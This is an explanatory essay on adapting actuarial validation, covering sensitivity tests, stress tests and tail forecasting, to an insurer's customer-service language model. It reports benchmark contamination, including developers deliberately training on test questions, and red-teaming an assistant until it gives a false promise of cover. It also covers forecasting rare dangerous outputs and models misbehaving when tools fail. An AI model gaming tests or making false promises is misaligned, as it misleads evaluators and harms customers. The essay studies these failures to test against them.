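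The method works because the actuary controls what goes into the model. The insurer has no such control over a language model, and usually cannot even inspect its training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test questions get into that text, a problem testers call contamination. Web scrapers may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the answers. Developers may also train on question sets that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately add its questions to raise the score.

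Contamination can raise scores considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks. Another copy of the model, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks themselves, averaged 53.3 per cent.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has direct evidence of leaked test questions. The researchers studied four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to produce other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched. By that rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base,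 from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

When the researchers marked every leaked answer wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The second score is probably too low, because ERNIE might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. But the spelling mistake is hard to explain unless ERNIE had seen the problem.

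Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, report a less worrying result. They compared the scores of 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks with their scores on paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The rankings from original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect leaks, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on one benchmark's questions fell 17 places when ranked on paraphrases.

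The two findings are compatible. The 47 models belong to older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and Xiao and Cheng accept that rankings change when one model has memorised far more than its rivals, as ERNIE apparently had. A stable ranking is also useful only for choosing between suppliers. The insurer's pass criteria are absolute rates, so if leaked questions added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same but the insurer could approve an assistant that should have failed.

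Private, newly written questions are the nearest thing to hold-out data. The insurer's website is a poor source for them because the supplier may have trained its model on the site's FAQ page, perhaps on a version with last year's limits. Claims handlers can write new questions, or alter the facts in old transcripts so that the right answer changes.

Every test run sends the private questions to the supplier's servers, so the supplier could keep them. A contract can forbid this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution. Google and its partners ran confidential tests on a Gemini model inside a secured computing environment, where Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. A home insurer is unlikely to get such an arrangement soon, so it will have to rely on the contract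 and regularly replace some of its questions.

The insurer can also inflate its score by tuning and testing on the same questions. Suppose its team runs 1,000 questions, rewrites the system prompt to fix the failures, and runs the same 1,000 again. The score will rise, partly because the prompt now fits those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes when testers adjust prompts and settings. Its guide recommends using a handful of questions for first experiments and 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and the insurer should probably reverse them so that most questions are kept for the final run. A few hundred questions are enough to improve a prompt, but detecting a rare failure takes far more (see the later discussion of sample size).

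### Treating the score as an assumption

The Actuarial Standards Board defines an assumption as an explicit input that comes from data, professional judgement or a rule set by someone else. A scoring method fits that definition because someone has to judge what counts as a false promise, and the scorer's error rate, which affects every reported result, has to come from data.

People's answers are the usual reference for scoring, but people disagree too. The International Actuarial Association suggests having several people label the same items independently and then resolve their differences. Those differences are also useful for testing the assistant. If two experienced handlers read the wording and disagree about whether the policy covers a ruined carpet, the wording probably does not settle the matter, and the correct reply under the purpose statement is to pass the conversation to staff.

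Handlers cannot read a million conversations a month, so the insurer will want a second language model to judge them, and that model needs validating too. NAAIMES advises testers to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample. Bean and colleagues did this for the model that screened their articles. Against human labels for 50 articles, it achieved a respectable F1 score of 84 per cent. F1 combines the share of relevant articles that the model selected with the share of its selections that were relevant. The insurer needs both figures, because the combined score does not show how often the model made each kind of error. NIST still lists the validation of language models as judges among its open questions.

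The two rates that matter are sensitivity, the share of false promises that the judge catches, and specificity, the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and that 1 per cent of the assistant's replies contain a false promise. In 10,000 replies, the result would be:

| | Judge raises an alarm | Judge passes the reply | Total |
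|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable reply | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

About two thirds of the alarms (198 of 293) are false. The judge is right about nearly every reply, but there are 99 acceptable replies for each false promise, so a 2 per cent error rate on acceptable replies produces more alarms than the real failures do. If the insurer reported the judge's figure uncorrected, it would give the rate of false promises as 2.93 per cent, almost three times the true rate.

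The insurer can correct the figure if it knows both rates. The share of alarms is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false alarms from all the other replies. Solving that for the true rate gives:

true rate = (share of alarms + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0093 ÷ 0.93, or 1 per cent. The bias depends on the true rate, so subtracting a fixed amount from every result would not work. This judge overstates the rate when fewer than about 29 per cent of replies are bad, and understates it when more are.

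*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on these two rates, estimated from a calibration set of replies scored by both people and the judge. It also recommends a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both the calibration set and the test. Suppose the handlers had approved 500 replies and the judge wrongly raised an alarm on ten. The estimated specificity would be 98 per cent, but the true figure could easily be 97 or 99. The corrected rate of false promises would be about 2.1 per cent if specificity were 99 per cent, but slightly below zero if it were 97, which is impossible and means that the judge's errors alone could account for every alarm.

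The judge's sensitivity is hard to measure because false promises are rare. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only about ten, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 95 per cent of them from one that catches 80 per cent. Handlers can write false promises and mix them in, but the judge may catch these more easily than the assistant's real ones.

A calibration is also specific to the model whose replies the handlers scored. Suppose the insurer tries a second supplier, whose model makes false promises at the same 1 per cent rate but writes longer replies with more caveats, and the judge's specificity on these is only 96 per cent. The judge would flag 4.91 per cent of replies. Using the old calibration, the insurer would estimate a false-promise rate of 3.1 per cent and reject a supplier that is no worse than the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)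 warns against this and says that testers should have to justify sharing a calibration between models.

All these figures are based on one false promise per hundred replies, but the insurer's limit is one in 100,000. At that limit, a million conversations (counting one reply in each) would contain ten false promises, and the judge would catch nine or ten of them while raising about 20,000 false alarms. Correcting for the judge's errors could not make the estimate reliable, because the insurer would have to know the specificity to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. A judge with the same error rates would be adequate for testing the limit on needless handovers, which is one in ten, because about five in six of its alarms would be genuine at that rate.

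The judge can still help find false promises if the insurer uses it as a filter. It reduces a million replies to about 20,000, which handlers could read in about 330 hours a month at one a minute. The assistant has to quote the relevant clause, so ordinary software can do part of the checking by comparing the quotation with the policy word for word. That would catch every invented clause, but not a genuine clause that the assistant has misapplied.

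## Sensitivity testing: changing one input at a time

When claims handlers mark one of the assistant's replies, the mark covers only that question in that wording. It does not show whether the reply would have changed if the customer had made a typing error, or had never bought the optional cover. Actuaries look into this kind of problem with a sensitivity test, in which they change an input and check whether the output changes as they expected. (The word means something different here from the judge's sensitivity, which was the share of false promises it caught.)

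### A worked test on an annuity

Suppose an insurer sells an annuity that pays £10,000 at the end of every year for as long as the customer lives. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the customer has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, although real death rates rise with age, and that money earns 4 per cent interest. If q is the death rate and i the interest rate, the annuity's value today is:

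value = £10,000 × (1 − q) ÷ (i + q)

This gives £105,556. The actuary picks the death rate as the key assumption and tests a 10 per cent fall, to 4.5 per cent a year. Before running the model, the actuary writes down the expected result. Customers will live longer and collect more payments, so the value should rise. The average number of payments rises from 19 to 21.2, or about 12 per cent, but the extra payments come late and are worth less today, so the value should rise by less than 12 per cent.

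The model gives £112,353, an increase of 6.4 per cent, which is consistent with the expected rise. If a programmer had cut the chance of survival by 10 per cent instead of the chance of death, the value would have dropped to about £46,000, and the drop would have exposed the mistake.

In ASOP No. 56, the Actuarial Standards Board lists sensitivity testing both as a way to test a model and as a way to validate its output. It suits both purposes because a change in the wrong direction usually means that somebody has made a mistake in the formulas, while a change in the right direction but of an implausible size may mean that the formulas are correct but the model represents its subject badly. Actuaries who report a model's results should understand its major sensitivities, and should make a reasonable attempt to learn them even when someone else built the model.

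Under Article 242(4) of the Solvency II rules, European insurers that calculate their required capital with an internal model must also be able to explain why changing a key assumption significantly alters the capital requirement, when it does, and show how their decisions take this into account. Key assumptions include what managers would do in future, such as cutting bonuses in a crisis. For the annuity, the explanation is that people who live longer collect more payments, and the insurer might allow for this by buying reinsurance against people living longer than expected.

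### Inputs that act together

An actuary who changes one input at a time can miss how inputs interact. If the interest rate falls from 4 to 3 per cent and the death rate stays at 5 per cent, the annuity's value rises by £13,194. The lower death rate alone added £6,797. Making both changes together adds £21,778, which is £1,787 more than the sum of the separate increases, because longer lives bring more late payments and a lower interest rate makes late payments more valuable.

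The gap in the annuity is small, but overlapping exclusions can hide an effect completely. Suppose a home policy excludes gradual leaks and any leak in a house that has stood empty for 60 days. A customer then claims for a gradual leak in a house that has been empty that long. If a tester deletes only one of the exclusions, the insurer still refuses the claim because of the other, so testing each in turn would lead the tester to conclude that neither exclusion matters.

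A variance-based index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoids this mistake. The tester varies all the inputs and divides the variance of the output among them. The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance of the output Y that X explains on its own:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average output for a given value of X. Suppose each exclusion is present half the time, independently of the other, and Y is 1 if the insurer pays and 0 if it refuses. The insurer pays in only one of the four combinations, so the variance of Y is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average of Y is 1/2 when the gradual-leak exclusion is absent and 0 when it is present, and the variance of those two averages is 1/16. The index is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or one third. The other exclusion also has an index of one third, and the remaining third of the variance comes from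 their interaction. A second measure, the total index, adds an input's interactions to its own share and is two thirds for each exclusion.

In the same calculation for the annuity, with two equally likely death rates and two equally likely interest rates, the interaction accounts for only 0.3 per cent of the variance, so an actuary could safely test those two inputs separately.

### Florida's Form S-6

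The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology decides which hurricane models insurers can use to justify their home premiums. In Form S-6, it requires model makers to vary their inputs together. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) explains that changing one input at a time can't detect interactions between inputs or account for correlations between them.

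The form comes with 100 random combinations of the inputs for each of hurricane categories 1, 3 and 5. The modelling firm runs every combination over southern Florida, with an identical $100,000 masonry house at each of 682 points on land, and works out the expected loss. At present, only new firms and firms whose changes to their wind calculations could affect the conclusions have to complete the form. Under the 2027 standards, every firm will have to complete it.

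The firm analyses sensitivity and uncertainty separately. Sensitivity is how far the loss moves when an input moves. The firm measures it with a standardised regression coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which the loss changes when the input rises by one standard deviation. Uncertainty analysis shows how much of the doubt about the loss comes from doubt about each input. Its measure is the percentage by which the variance of the loss would shrink, on average, if somebody found out the input's true value. This is the first-order Sobol index under another name. The commission's own demonstration produced these figures, though it warns that a particular firm's results may differ significantly:

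| Input | Coefficient, category 1 | Share of variance, category 1 | Coefficient, category 5 | Share of variance, category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the storm's centre | −0.39 | 14.2% | −0.13 | 2.8% |
| Distance from the centre to the strongest winds | 0.44 | 16.9% | 0.94 | 88.7% |
| Forward speed of the storm | 0.07 | 0.6% | −0.04 | 0.0% |
| Shape of the wind field | 0.60 | 37.6% | 0.11 | 1.7% |
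| Factor converting upper winds to surface winds | 0.36 | 15.0% | 0.34 | 12.8% |
| Pressure far from the storm | 0.09 | 1.4% | 0.06 | 0.7% |

The coefficient for central pressure is negative, as expected, because lower pressure means a stronger storm and larger losses. The sensitivity and uncertainty analyses can rank inputs differently. In category 1, central pressure ranks above the conversion factor for sensitivity but below it for uncertainty. The category 1 shares add up to only 86 per cent, and interactions probably account for much of the rest. The category 5 shares add up to 107 per cent, perhaps because central pressure and the distance to the strongest winds are correlated in that sample, so their shares overlap.

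### How much a language model's answers depend on wording

Sensitivity tests on language models mostly change the wording or layout of the prompt. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning (recounted in Sadrieh, 2026, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). The models of that time are now obsolete, and later work suggests that some of the reported sensitivity came from how the answers were scored.

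Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. With a rigid scoring rule, the accuracy of one small model, Gemma-2, on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, across 140,000 answers from four models, that much of the difference in accuracy between formats was due to whether software could parse the answer.

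An average score can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the replies to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and the replies were consistently right or consistently wrong for only 73 per cent of the questions. For about one question in four, then, whether a customer gets a correct answer depends on how somebody phrased the prompt. An insurer should not find that reassuring, although Hua and colleagues do.

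Sadrieh's own experiments on four models help to explain the difference. On average, 54 per cent of the variability for individual examples came from how the phrasing interacted with the example, and on some tasks the share was above 70 per cent. A single phrasing is seldom the best or worst for every example, so the insurer could not solve the problem by finding a good phrasing, even if it could make customers use it.

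Newer models do better but still make mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 current models 136 families of easy questions. Each family has four versions that need the same reasoning but differ in details such as names or the order of clauses, and each model answered every version six times. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of getting all four versions right four times each averaged 85.8 per cent. On the same two measures, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked twelfth, fell from 91.2 to 63.0 per cent.

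Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from versions that a model got wrong every time. The other half came from answers that varied between runs of identical text, a separate problem that calls for repeated runs. The figures are also harsher than an insurer's would be, because the researchers kept a version only if at least one of seven earlier models had got it wrong, and more than half of the questions include a picture. On the text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 per cent.

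Policyholders in a hurry also make typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors cut the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points on average in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. A good score on clean text does not rule out such a drop. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both correctly answered about 99 per cent of a set of programming questions. When the researchers altered the inputs to the programs, GPT-5.2 lost about a fifth of its accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none.

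### Why the actuary's version of the test fails on text

An actuary can lower a death rate by 1, 10 or 20 per cent and watch the effect grow, but text has no natural unit of change. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions in five ways and used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how far each rewrite had moved from the original. Typing errors moved the text by about 0.36 on average, while making it more ambiguous moved it by only about 0.07. On that scale, misspelling "washing machine" could count as a bigger change than adding "possibly for a few weeks", yet only the second could affect whether the policy pays.

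Researchers have tried to grade input changes by strength, with limited success. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), stronger changes generally altered more answers, as they should, but changes rated at zero strength often altered more than 20 per cent of answers.

The tester also has no theory to predict how rewording a question should affect an imperfect model. The annuity test worked because the actuary could predict a rise of less than 12 per cent. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to decide whether a home insurance policy's cover for escape of water applied to a customer's damage. The researchers asked the same question in several forms. When the question contained a negation, the models' answers were sometimes the opposite of people's judgements, but the researchers found no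 predictable pattern across models, question forms and scenarios.

An insurer with such a model could therefore meet only half of the duty in Article 242(4). It could not explain why one wording works and another fails, but it could show how its decisions allow for the sensitivity, for example by passing a conversation to staff when two rewordings of a question get different answers.

### Metamorphic testing

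Software testers use metamorphic testing when a program's correct output is unknown or impractical to establish. They run the program on two or more related inputs and check a relation between the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a researcher named Chen. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the formal rule that if a specified relation holds between the inputs, another specified relation must hold between the outputs. For example, if two film reviews differ only by a synonym, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative must put both in the same group.

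Actuaries already use such relations, which Florida's hurricane standards call logical relationships. With everything else held constant, the expected loss must fall as the deductible rises, and must not rise as construction quality improves. A reviewer can tell that a model has broken one of these rules without knowing the true expected loss for any house.

Two relations suit the insurer's assistant. Its answer about cover must stay the same if the tester changes the customer's name, and must change if the tester removes the clause that provides the cover. The policy wording supplies the theory that was missing for rewordings. *InsClaimBench* (2026) works through a claim in which the facts trigger an exclusion but an exception to that exclusion preserves the cover. The decision follows by logic, so a tester who deletes the exception knows that the claim must fail.

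A tester can also use the logic to predict how two inputs interact. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a construction policy with a chain of exceptions. The policy does not pay for damage that builders cause in order to reach a defective part, unless the project is worth at least £100 million. If the defect is in the design, that threshold rises to £500 million. Raising the project's value from £80 million to £200 million must therefore change the answer for a workmanship defect but not for a design defect.

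When changing the name, the tester has to change it in the policy records as well as in the question, or the assistant may rightly point out that the person asking is not the policyholder. Before deleting a clause, the tester should have a claims handler confirm that nothing else in the policy provides the same cover. In both tests, the tester must compare the assistant's decisions rather than its wording.

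### Wrong flips and missed changes

Suppose the tester collects 500 questions about damage that only one clause of the policy covers, and the assistant correctly answers "covered" to 480 of them. The tester then asks those 480 questions twice more, once with a new name and once with the clause removed. If the assistant hands a question over to staff, that counts as a changed answer.

| Change | What the answer must do | Failures out of 480 | Rate |
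|---|---|---|---|
| New customer name | Stay the same | 6 | 1.25% wrong flips |
| Cover clause removed | Change | 36 | 7.5% missed changes |

The insurer needs both rates, because an assistant that answered "covered" to everything would have no wrong flips but would miss every change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about moral judgements, where a model that always gives the same generic answer looks perfectly stable.

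Accuracy is a poor substitute for either rate. If the new name also corrected three of the 20 answers that were wrong at first, accuracy would fall only from 96 to 95.4 per cent, although nine answers had changed. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5 per cent of their answers after the same kind of rewording, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

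Six wrong flips do not prove that the assistant treats some names differently, because some answers would have changed without a new name. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, used two useful controls, measuring how much the answers varied when nothing had changed and swapping names within the same gender and racial group. If repeating the same questions changed four of the insurer's 480 answers, the new name would account for only about two of the six flips.

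If a real difference remained, the insurer would still not know its cause, because a name can suggest social status as well as race (*AgentFairBench*, 2026). The difference may also be small. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

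The missed changes should worry this insurer more. In each one, the assistant promises cover that the policy lacks, which is the worst outcome in the purpose statement. Kelly and colleagues found a similar fault in 8 per cent of the wrong answers they examined. In those cases, the model answered the familiar version of a question and ignored the changed detail. A typical home policy may be just as familiar to the assistant's model from its training text.

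The test questions with a clause removed represent customers who never bought an optional cover. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns optional cover the customer lacks, a 7.5 per cent rate of missed changes would produce 75 false promises per million conversations, when the limit is ten. The word-for-word check on quotations would stop only some of these.

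## Testing extreme inputs and working back from the worst outcome

The assistant missed changes when answering everyday questions, while everything else was working. An insurer that fixed those errors would still not know how the assistant performs on the night of a storm, or what could make it mislead hundreds of people in one month. Actuaries use three tests for such cases. In a boundary test, they set an input to the limit of its range, where the right answer is usually obvious. In a stress test, they run the model under severe but plausible conditions. In a reverse stress test, they start from ruin and look for the most likely way it could happen.

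### Boundary tests

Suppose a life insurer starts the year with 1,000 customers. By the end of it, 5 per cent have died and 10 per cent of the survivors have lapsed, meaning they stopped paying and lost their cover. That leaves 855. A programmer who adds the two rates and takes off 15 per cent gets 850, which looks reasonable. But if a tester sets the lapse rate to 100 per cent, the right answer is zero and the faulty formula gives minus 50 customers.

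The annuity model from the sensitivity tests passes at both extremes of the death rate. If everyone dies within the year, the annuity is worth nothing. If nobody ever dies, it pays £10,000 a year for ever, which is worth £250,000 at 4 per cent interest. Because the value falls steadily as the death rate rises, every other answer must lie between these two.

Boundary tests also show where a model stops being usable. *Machine Learning approaches to outlier detection* (2021) says that most actuarial models are not designed for extremes such as very low interest rates, although life insurers run them through thousands of combined stresses. The International Actuarial Association advises testers to consider "boundary" and "tail-end" cases for AI too, since the training data may include few of them. It adds that AI models may be inherently unsuited to such cases, so the tests should establish where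 the boundaries are.

Some of these tests are easy to write for the assistant. If a customer sends an empty message, the assistant should ask for the question. If a customer writes that the house has been empty since May and that she was in the kitchen when the pipe burst, the assistant should ask which is true or pass her to staff. A forty-page email chain may be longer than the model can process, so the tester needs to know what the surrounding software cuts, which might include the policy wording.

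The policy's limits make better tests than the limits of customers' messages, which a tester cannot list because customers can type anything. If the policy excludes leaks in a house that has stood empty for 60 days, the tester can ask about 59, 60 and 61 days and know the right answer each time.

A model that passes at the limits may still fail on cases in between. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, with different names and numbers. They counted a failure only when the majority answer over repeated runs was wrong. On one problem, 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 81 per cent of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35. A tester would have had no reason to choose either value as an extreme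 case beforehand.

### Stress tests and events not in data

A stress test changes many inputs at once. Lloyd's of London, a market where groups called syndicates sell insurance, runs an annual exercise called Realistic Disaster Scenarios. Intelligent Insurer's *CyberCube unveils new cyber scenarios for Lloyd's market* (2022) describes three scenarios that an analytics firm designed for the exercise: a power cut caused by a cyber attack, a widespread malware outbreak and the failure of a cloud provider. A syndicate can work out what each scenario would cost without first deciding how likely it is.

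Scenarios also help with what actuaries call events not in data, which are possible losses that are missing from the records. An average of past claims leaves them out and is therefore too low. Suppose the home insurer's actuary estimates a one in 40 chance that a court ruling will add £4 million to the cost of open claims. The table of past payments doesn't reflect this, so the actuary adds £4 million ÷ 40, or £100,000, to the reserve of £4.65 million. The one in 40 is a judgement, but leaving the ruling out would also be a judgement, because it would treat the chance as zero.

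A storm is the obvious scenario for the assistant. It might handle 400,000 conversations in one week, many of them with people typing on phones in the dark. Many would ask about fences and sheds, which this policy covers only as an option. The tool that looks up each customer's options might fail under the load. The scenario should include tool failures because, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, models often misbehave when tools fail unexpectedly.

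The tester can simulate the storm by switching off the lookup tool and asking 200 questions about fences as customers who never bought the option. The assistant should pass all 200 to staff. If it instead tells 70 of the customers (35 per cent) that they are covered, the test has found an error that would never show up with the tool working.

### Starting from ruin

Article 242(6) of the Solvency II rules, published by EIOPA, requires an insurer validating an internal model to include a reverse stress test, which identifies the "most probable stresses" that would threaten the insurer's viability. The test is part of a comparison between what the model covers and what it should cover. If the model leaves out the risk most likely to ruin the insurer, the model's capital figure is of little use.

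The words "most probable" make the test harder than inventing a disaster. Suppose the large insurer that runs the assistant would fail if it lost £25 million more than expected in a year. It has two main risks, storm claims and a shortfall in its reserves, with standard deviations of £8 million and £6 million. If the two are independent and follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the likelihood of losing x on storms and y on reserves is proportional to:

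exp(−½ × [(x ÷ 8)² + (y ÷ 6)²])

A storm loss of £25 million would ruin the insurer by itself, but it is more than three standard deviations from the average. The most likely way to lose £25 million in total is a storm loss of £16 million combined with a reserve shortfall of £9 million, which are 2 and 1.5 standard deviations from their averages. This combination is nearly six times as likely as the £25 million storm loss alone. A manager who considered only the storm would miss the combination the insurer should prepare for.

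Even insurers with years of practice have trouble with reverse stress tests. In its *Model Validation workshop* (2019), Lloyd's listed the most common problems in the validation reports it had reviewed that year. Reverse stress tests topped both the list of critical issues, where the report failed Lloyd's minimum standards and needed immediate attention, and the list of material issues, which insurers had to fix by the next submission.

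### Red-teaming finds a route but not its probability

In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a system do something it should not. Like a reverse stress test, red-teaming starts from the bad outcome and works backwards. A red team might keep trying to get a written promise of cover for a gradual leak until the assistant gives one.

The insurer then knows that a false promise is possible, which it could have assumed, and has an example that may help with a repair, but it does not know how often customers would run into the fault. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of automated red-teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Automated red-teaming steers its search towards prompts that trigger faults, so it does not show how common those prompts are. A red team can also miss faults in areas it did not search, so finding none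 does not show that the assistant is safe.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the missing probability with extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Actuaries have long used it to estimate the risk of floods and storms worse than any on record.

Since a model's replies vary from run to run, the method gives each question an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If p is one in 1,000, a test that asks the question once will almost certainly record a pass, but p still measures how close the question comes to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

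s = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of questions above a given score is roughly a straight line:

log(share of questions scoring above s) = a × s + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n questions, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

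s(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 questions. The worst of them produces a false promise once in 1,000 replies, the tenth worst once in 10,000, and the others in the top ten lie on the line between. For a tenfold increase in the number of questions, −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. A straight line means that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase:

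| Number of questions | −log₁₀ p for the worst one | Chance of a false promise when a customer asks it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

The insurer limits the total number of false promises, so it also has to add up the probabilities along the line. The worst 1 per cent of questions would produce about 5.4 false promises per million conversations, and about three of these would come from questions rarer than any in the test. If the other 99 per cent of questions added no more than four, the assistant would stay within the limit of ten.

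Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and made forecasts for four Claude models, all now obsolete. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the results instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

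| What they forecast | Meaning | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest p among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Chance that at least one of n replies is bad | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, too crude to tell whether an assistant makes five false promises or fifteen. The top-ten line was still more accurate than the log-normal curve. It also underestimated worst-query risk less often, 34 per cent of the time against 72 per cent for the curve. Errors were much smaller for more common behaviour. When the researchers measured p by repeatedly sampling full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for worst-query risk was 0.17.

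Aggregate risk suits harms where a single case is too many. It would not help this insurer, because an assistant that averages the permitted ten false promises a month is almost certain to make at least one.

Measuring p also takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specified output, which takes a single pass through the model. A false promise can be worded in countless ways, so the insurer would have to sample tens of thousands of replies per question to measure a probability of one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a way to estimate probabilities about that small from 500 samples, but the method needs more access to the model than a supplier's customers usually get.

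### When the line stops being straight

The forecast depends on the test containing the same kinds of question as real use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about a leaking heat pump, and the assistant falsely promises cover in 30 per cent of those. A random test of 1,000 questions has about a one in ten chance of including a question about a leaking heat pump. A month of a million conversations would include about 100 of them and produce about 30 false promises. Without such a question in the test, the insurer would fit its line to the other questions and forecast fewer than ten false promises.

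In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show mathematically that a missing kind of input lowers the forecast. Random noise usually raises it when the line is fitted to ten scores, and a curved tail can raise or lower it. They also tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

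Their remedy is to retrain the model until its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 on the WildChat prompts. An insurer that rents its model cannot retrain it this way, but it can do what actuaries do about events missing from their data, and ask claims handlers which kinds of question the transcripts lack. The handlers would probably mention questions about heat pumps.

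Other researchers avoid extrapolation by making rare failures appear more often in the test. Kim and colleagues concentrated on inputs similar to those that had already failed, then reweighted the results, much as the insurer did when it tested extra questions on subsidence. For one model and problem, random testing needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. But they could list every possible version of each problem, which nobody can do for customers' messages.

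Eshra and colleagues do not need such a list. They generate random prompts, keep the ones with the worst results, generate similar prompts and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts each round, four rounds reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Using as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often prompts make models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use. The insurer could use this method to compare two suppliers, but not to check its limit of one in 100,000.

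Real conversations solve that problem only while customers keep asking the same things. A storm, a new product or a redesigned claims form could quickly change the mix of questions the insurer receives. Williams and colleagues, who replay past conversations with a new model, describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

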